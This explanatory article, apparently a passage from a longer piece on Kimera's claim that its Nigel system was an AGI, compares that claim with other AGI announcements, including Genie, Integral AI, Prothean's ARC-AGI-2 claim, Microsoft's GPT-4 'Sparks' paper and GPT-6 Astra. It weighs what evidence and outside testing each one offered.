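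In the April 2018 release, Kimera also quoted Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, as saying that inventing a master algorithm, a single algorithm able to learn anything from data, "would be one of the greatest advances in the history of science". Domingos did not mention Kimera or suggest that anyone had invented such an algorithm. Kimera itself equated a master algorithm with its own kind of AGI.

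### The May 2018 webinar

In the same release, Kimera invited people to a "Technical Deep Dive" webinar on 3 May 2018, where it would share "the science and implementation of its AGI". In its notice for the webinar, the company conceded that AGI needed further details and outside investigation, which was close to what Etzioni had asked for almost two years earlier.

The token pre-sale was due to open eleven days after the webinar, which suggests that the webinar was also meant to attract buyers. Kimera could still have presented useful evidence by explaining how the algorithm distinguishes causes from coincidences, showing a log of Nigel's mistakes, or letting viewers choose a task that the staff had not prepared for.

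No recording or independent account of the webinar has turned up, so it is unclear whether it took place or what Kimera showed. Even an excellent presentation would not have replaced an outside investigation, and Kimera is not known to have arranged one.

### Shita as a critic of other AGI claims

Shita, who now promotes a "Theory of General Intelligence", has become a critic of AGI claims himself. System Malfunction interviewed him about large language models for a series on people whose views the mainstream of the field has resisted. The interviewer, who has known Shita for more than a decade, introduces him as "a 30-year veteran AGI researcher". This description is hard to reconcile with Kimera's own history, which says he began his AGI research in 2005.

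The introduction to the interview does not mention Nigel, and Shita does not appear to have published an account of what the project achieved or why it ended. Even without the code, he could usefully explain what the second beta showed, whether Nigel ever learned to read, and whether he still thinks it was an AGI.

Shita's doubts about language models fit his earlier position. In its July 2016 funding announcement, Kimera argued that deep learning, the technique behind language models, had "no obvious way to achieve human-like intelligence". Shita can consistently hold that Nigel was an early AGI and that language models are not if he thinks general intelligence depends on the right kind of learning rather than on how many tasks a system can do.

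But he would then face Etzioni's second question again, because others would need a way to test for that kind of learning. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) raises the same problem about executives at Nvidia and OpenAI who declared that AGI had arrived but didn't specify a definition or a test. Outsiders could at least examine OpenAI's system. ARC Prize, an independent evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra in unfamiliar environments where it had to work out the goals for itself. Nigel has no known result from a comparable test.

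## Other unverified claims of general intelligence

Other small companies besides Kimera have announced an AGI. Intelligent Artifacts, which Sevak Avakians founded in the United States in 2010, made the claim for a system called Genie. Prothean Systems and Integral AI made similar announcements in 2025. Claims from larger organisations have been more hedged and have concerned models that outsiders could use. Microsoft researchers made one about GPT-4 in 2023, and OpenAI's president made one about GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

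No one who assessed these systems appears to have compared them with Nigel. Fitzgerald and colleagues came closest in their survey, where they listed Nigel and Genie side by side but did not judge which was more advanced.

### Genie and Integral AI

Intelligent Artifacts claimed that Genie "eliminates current machine intelligence shortcomings". It put some code on public websites, so Fitzgerald and colleagues classed Genie as open source and Nigel as closed. These labels overstate the difference, because Genie's AGI platform required an account. The public code included a programming toolkit, which would normally show how to send data to a platform but not how the platform learns.

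Account holders could still have tested Genie by giving it unfamiliar tasks. The survey involved no testing, so its entry doesn't show how well Genie worked. The entry lists three of the company's commercial partners, including the helicopter maker Sikorsky. A journalist could have asked Sikorsky what Genie did for it, whereas Kimera never named the "tech giants" in its beta.

Integral AI, founded in 2021 by two former Google employees, announced "the world's first AGI-capable model" in December 2025. The company's criteria require an AGI system to teach itself new skills in new domains without existing datasets or human help, to do so safely and reliably, and to use no more energy than a person learning the same skill.

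The energy criterion is unusually easy to test. If a person takes ten hours to learn a skill, their brain uses about 0.2 kilowatt-hours, based on a common estimate of about 20 watts for the human brain. A robot whose computers draw one kilowatt would have to learn the same skill within 12 minutes to meet the criterion. But Integral AI gave no energy measurements or test scores in its announcement. It said that robots had learned new skills without supervision and that the model was demonstrated in an interactive sandbox.

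The one prominent outside response was favorable. In Singularity Weblog's *Did Integral AI's Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?* (2025), an interviewer who had spoken to Tarifi, the company's chief executive, described "a credible claim that AGI may have just arrived", or at least its foundation. Like Shita's podcast appearances, the interview let a founder explain his ideas, but it included no test of the robots.

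### Prothean's 400 puzzles

Prothean Systems went further and announced that it had surpassed AGI. It claimed that its system had solved all 400 tasks of a benchmark called ARC-AGI-2 in 0.887 seconds. The company invited researchers to verify this but did not publish the code they would have needed. A critic checked the claim anyway, using the company's public statements and the code of its online demo.

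ARC-AGI-2 is a collection of visual puzzles from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and runs competitions. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one example from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the solver must crop the picture to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and put each one into the hole that fits it.

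The puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge, and each is meant to be new so that memorised answers are useless. Chollet and colleagues tested candidate puzzles on 407 people, who solved about two-thirds of the test grids they attempted. Each puzzle in the evaluation sets was solved by at least two people. The best AI systems scored only 3% in May 2025.

The designers also tried to rule out crude methods. Entrants to a 2020 contest solved 49% of the hidden tasks in the first version of the benchmark between them, mostly with programs that searched through huge numbers of possible rules. Nigel's cinema test has the same weakness, since a program that only counted visits could have passed it.

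To check Prothean's number, one only needs to know how many puzzles there are. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* lists four sets:

| Set | Tasks | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000 | Yes |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Yes |
| Semi-private evaluation | 120 | No |
| Private evaluation | 120 | No |

No combination of these sets adds up to 400. The 1,000 training tasks also contradict Prothean's statement that the benchmark had no training data.

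The number probably came from the original ARC-AGI, which had 400 public training tasks and 400 public evaluation tasks. Prothean's instructions for verifying its result pointed to a nonexistent file in the older benchmark's code repository. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on that year's competition, lists 400 public training tasks for ARC-AGI-2, which conflicts with the website. But those are practice puzzles, and solving them all would not amount to solving the benchmark.

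The hidden tasks are a problem for Prothean whichever count is right. ARC Prize keeps them secret because a test can't measure learning if the test taker already knows the questions. A company working alone could therefore have solved only the public tasks, and a program that had stored the answers would also score 100% on them. Prothean's reported speed, about 2.2 milliseconds per puzzle, is consistent with looking up answers but does not prove that the system did so.

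The size of Prothean's claimed score was a weaker reason for doubt than its task count, which is wrong regardless of how well other systems perform. In December 2025 the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6%, and the winning entry in its competition scored 24%. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 95.0% for the model of the same name. Doubts based only on how high Prothean's score was would therefore have relied on a gap that another developer soon closed.

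### What Prothean's demo contained

The critic then compared Prothean's descriptions of its technology with what the demo did:

| What Prothean advertised | What the demo did |
|---|---|
| Runs on the user's device, without servers | Sent queries to Wikipedia and exchanged data with an online database |
| Chooses the best compression method for each piece of data | Called one standard compression library |
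| Detects sensitive data and keeps the system aligned | Searched the text for three patterns, such as email addresses and card numbers |
| Connects two concepts by their meaning | Counted the letters in both and chose words from a fixed list |

The method in the last row is easy to try by hand. The demo counted the letters in the two words, kept the last digit of the total and divided it by ten. "Dog" and "puppy" have eight letters between them and score 0.8, as do "dog" and "taxes".

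Prothean's white paper also contained mathematical errors. One formula is meant to calculate the depth of the tree in which the system supposedly stores data, which is the number of steps from the root to the farthest node. For a tree with six nodes, the formula gives a depth of eight, but six nodes allow five steps at most.

Another formula produces a "transcendence score". It combines four ratings into a weighted average between 0 and 1, multiplies that by the golden ratio (about 1.618), and keeps only the part after the decimal point. A system with an average of 0.61 scores 0.987, while a slightly better one with 0.62 scores 0.003. A perfect system scores 0.618, well below the system with an average of 0.61.

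The task count is the strongest of these findings because it contradicts Prothean's headline claim as stated. The formulas are the next strongest because they were supposed to describe the main system. The demo's simple code is the weakest evidence, since a demo may be a cut-down version of a better product and does not show what Prothean's private software could do. Prothean does not appear to have published a reply.

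In November 2025 ARC Prize made such claims easier to settle by announcing a programme that certifies scores on the hidden tasks, with a panel of academics to audit the process. Developers can also submit results to its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where other users review them, though ARC Prize checks those entries only in exceptional cases.

### The "Sparks" paper on GPT-4

Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft made a much more careful claim in their 2023 paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They argued that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI. They supported this with many pages of requests and answers. For example, they asked the model to draw a unicorn using code meant for technical diagrams, and to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail.

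"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" used odd tasks to test GPT-4 because the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in its training data. The paper also reported failures, including mistakes in arithmetic and planning, and acknowledged that its approach was subjective and informal.

The main objection was that outsiders could not fully repeat the work. Bubeck and colleagues had used an early version of GPT-4 that the public never received, so anyone who tried the same requests on the released model was testing a somewhat different system. OpenAI also kept the training data secret, and critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that scientists therefore could not tell how much of the model's success came from material in that data. The researchers' employer, Microsoft, also had a stake in the result as a major investor in OpenAI.

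Even so, readers could judge the answers for themselves and try similar requests. Kimera published no failures and only one exchange, the reply to the latecomer.

The paper is now mainly of historical interest because models have advanced so much since. The best scores on the original ARC-AGI puzzles were still around 34% in early 2024, a year after GPT-4's release, according to Chollet and colleagues. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98.5% on those puzzles and 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

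### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Gizmodo saw this as hype and pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a super useful term" earlier that year.

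Unlike Nigel, Astra went through a demanding outside test, a series of unfamiliar turn-based games that ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes. ARC Prize ran it with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test:

- With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and scored 62.7%.
- With a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9%.

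About 500 members of the public had played the games to provide a human baseline. With the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96% of levels.

OpenAI highlighted the 99.9%, while ARC Prize published both scores and declined to call Astra an AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they test only a small part of that ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop as saying "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Five AI labs sponsored ARC Prize's work on ARC-AGI-3, so it is not entirely separate from the industry, but its verdict was more cautious than Brockman's.

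AGI Society compared Astra's results with many tests researchers had proposed over the decades. It also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. A more capable internal model, not Astra, had generated OpenAI's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Kimera's account of Nigel raises a similar difficulty, because it covers versions from a 2010 prototype to the 2017 beta without making clear how much they had in common.

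### How Nigel compares

| System | Claim | What developers released | Who could test it | What testing found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigel | An AGI, later described as at "the baby stage" | Phone software | Invited users, then Android users who applied | No systematic outside test has surfaced |
| Genie | "A true AGI" | Some code and a platform | Account holders | The 2020 survey reports no tests |
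| GPT-4 | An early, incomplete AGI | Many examples, and a later version of the model | Microsoft's researchers, then the public | Broad abilities, with clear failures |
| Prothean's system | Beyond AGI | A white paper, a demo and some code | Anyone, but only the demo | A false task count and a very simple demo |
| Integral AI's model | "AGI-capable" | A sandbox | Unclear from the announcement | No independent test has surfaced |
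| GPT-6 Astra | AGI, in Brockman's personal view | A commercial model | Customers and outside evaluators | Very high scores, which ARC Prize did not consider proof of AGI |

The people making these claims all had a financial interest in them or worked for a company that did. None relied on a test that the field had already accepted as proof of AGI, and according to AGI Society, no such test exists. Several also described their systems as immature.

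Nigel stands out because Kimera offered a few anecdotes and no benchmark score. Prothean's claim was easier to refute because it included a specific figure that critics could check.

Kimera could not have used the ARC puzzles in 2016, since Chollet introduced them in 2019. But researchers already had the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games for testing whether one program can learn many different games. The objection that Nigel was built to learn from people's phones, not from games, would have been reasonable for a phone assistant but not for a system that was supposed to learn "without any domain restrictions".
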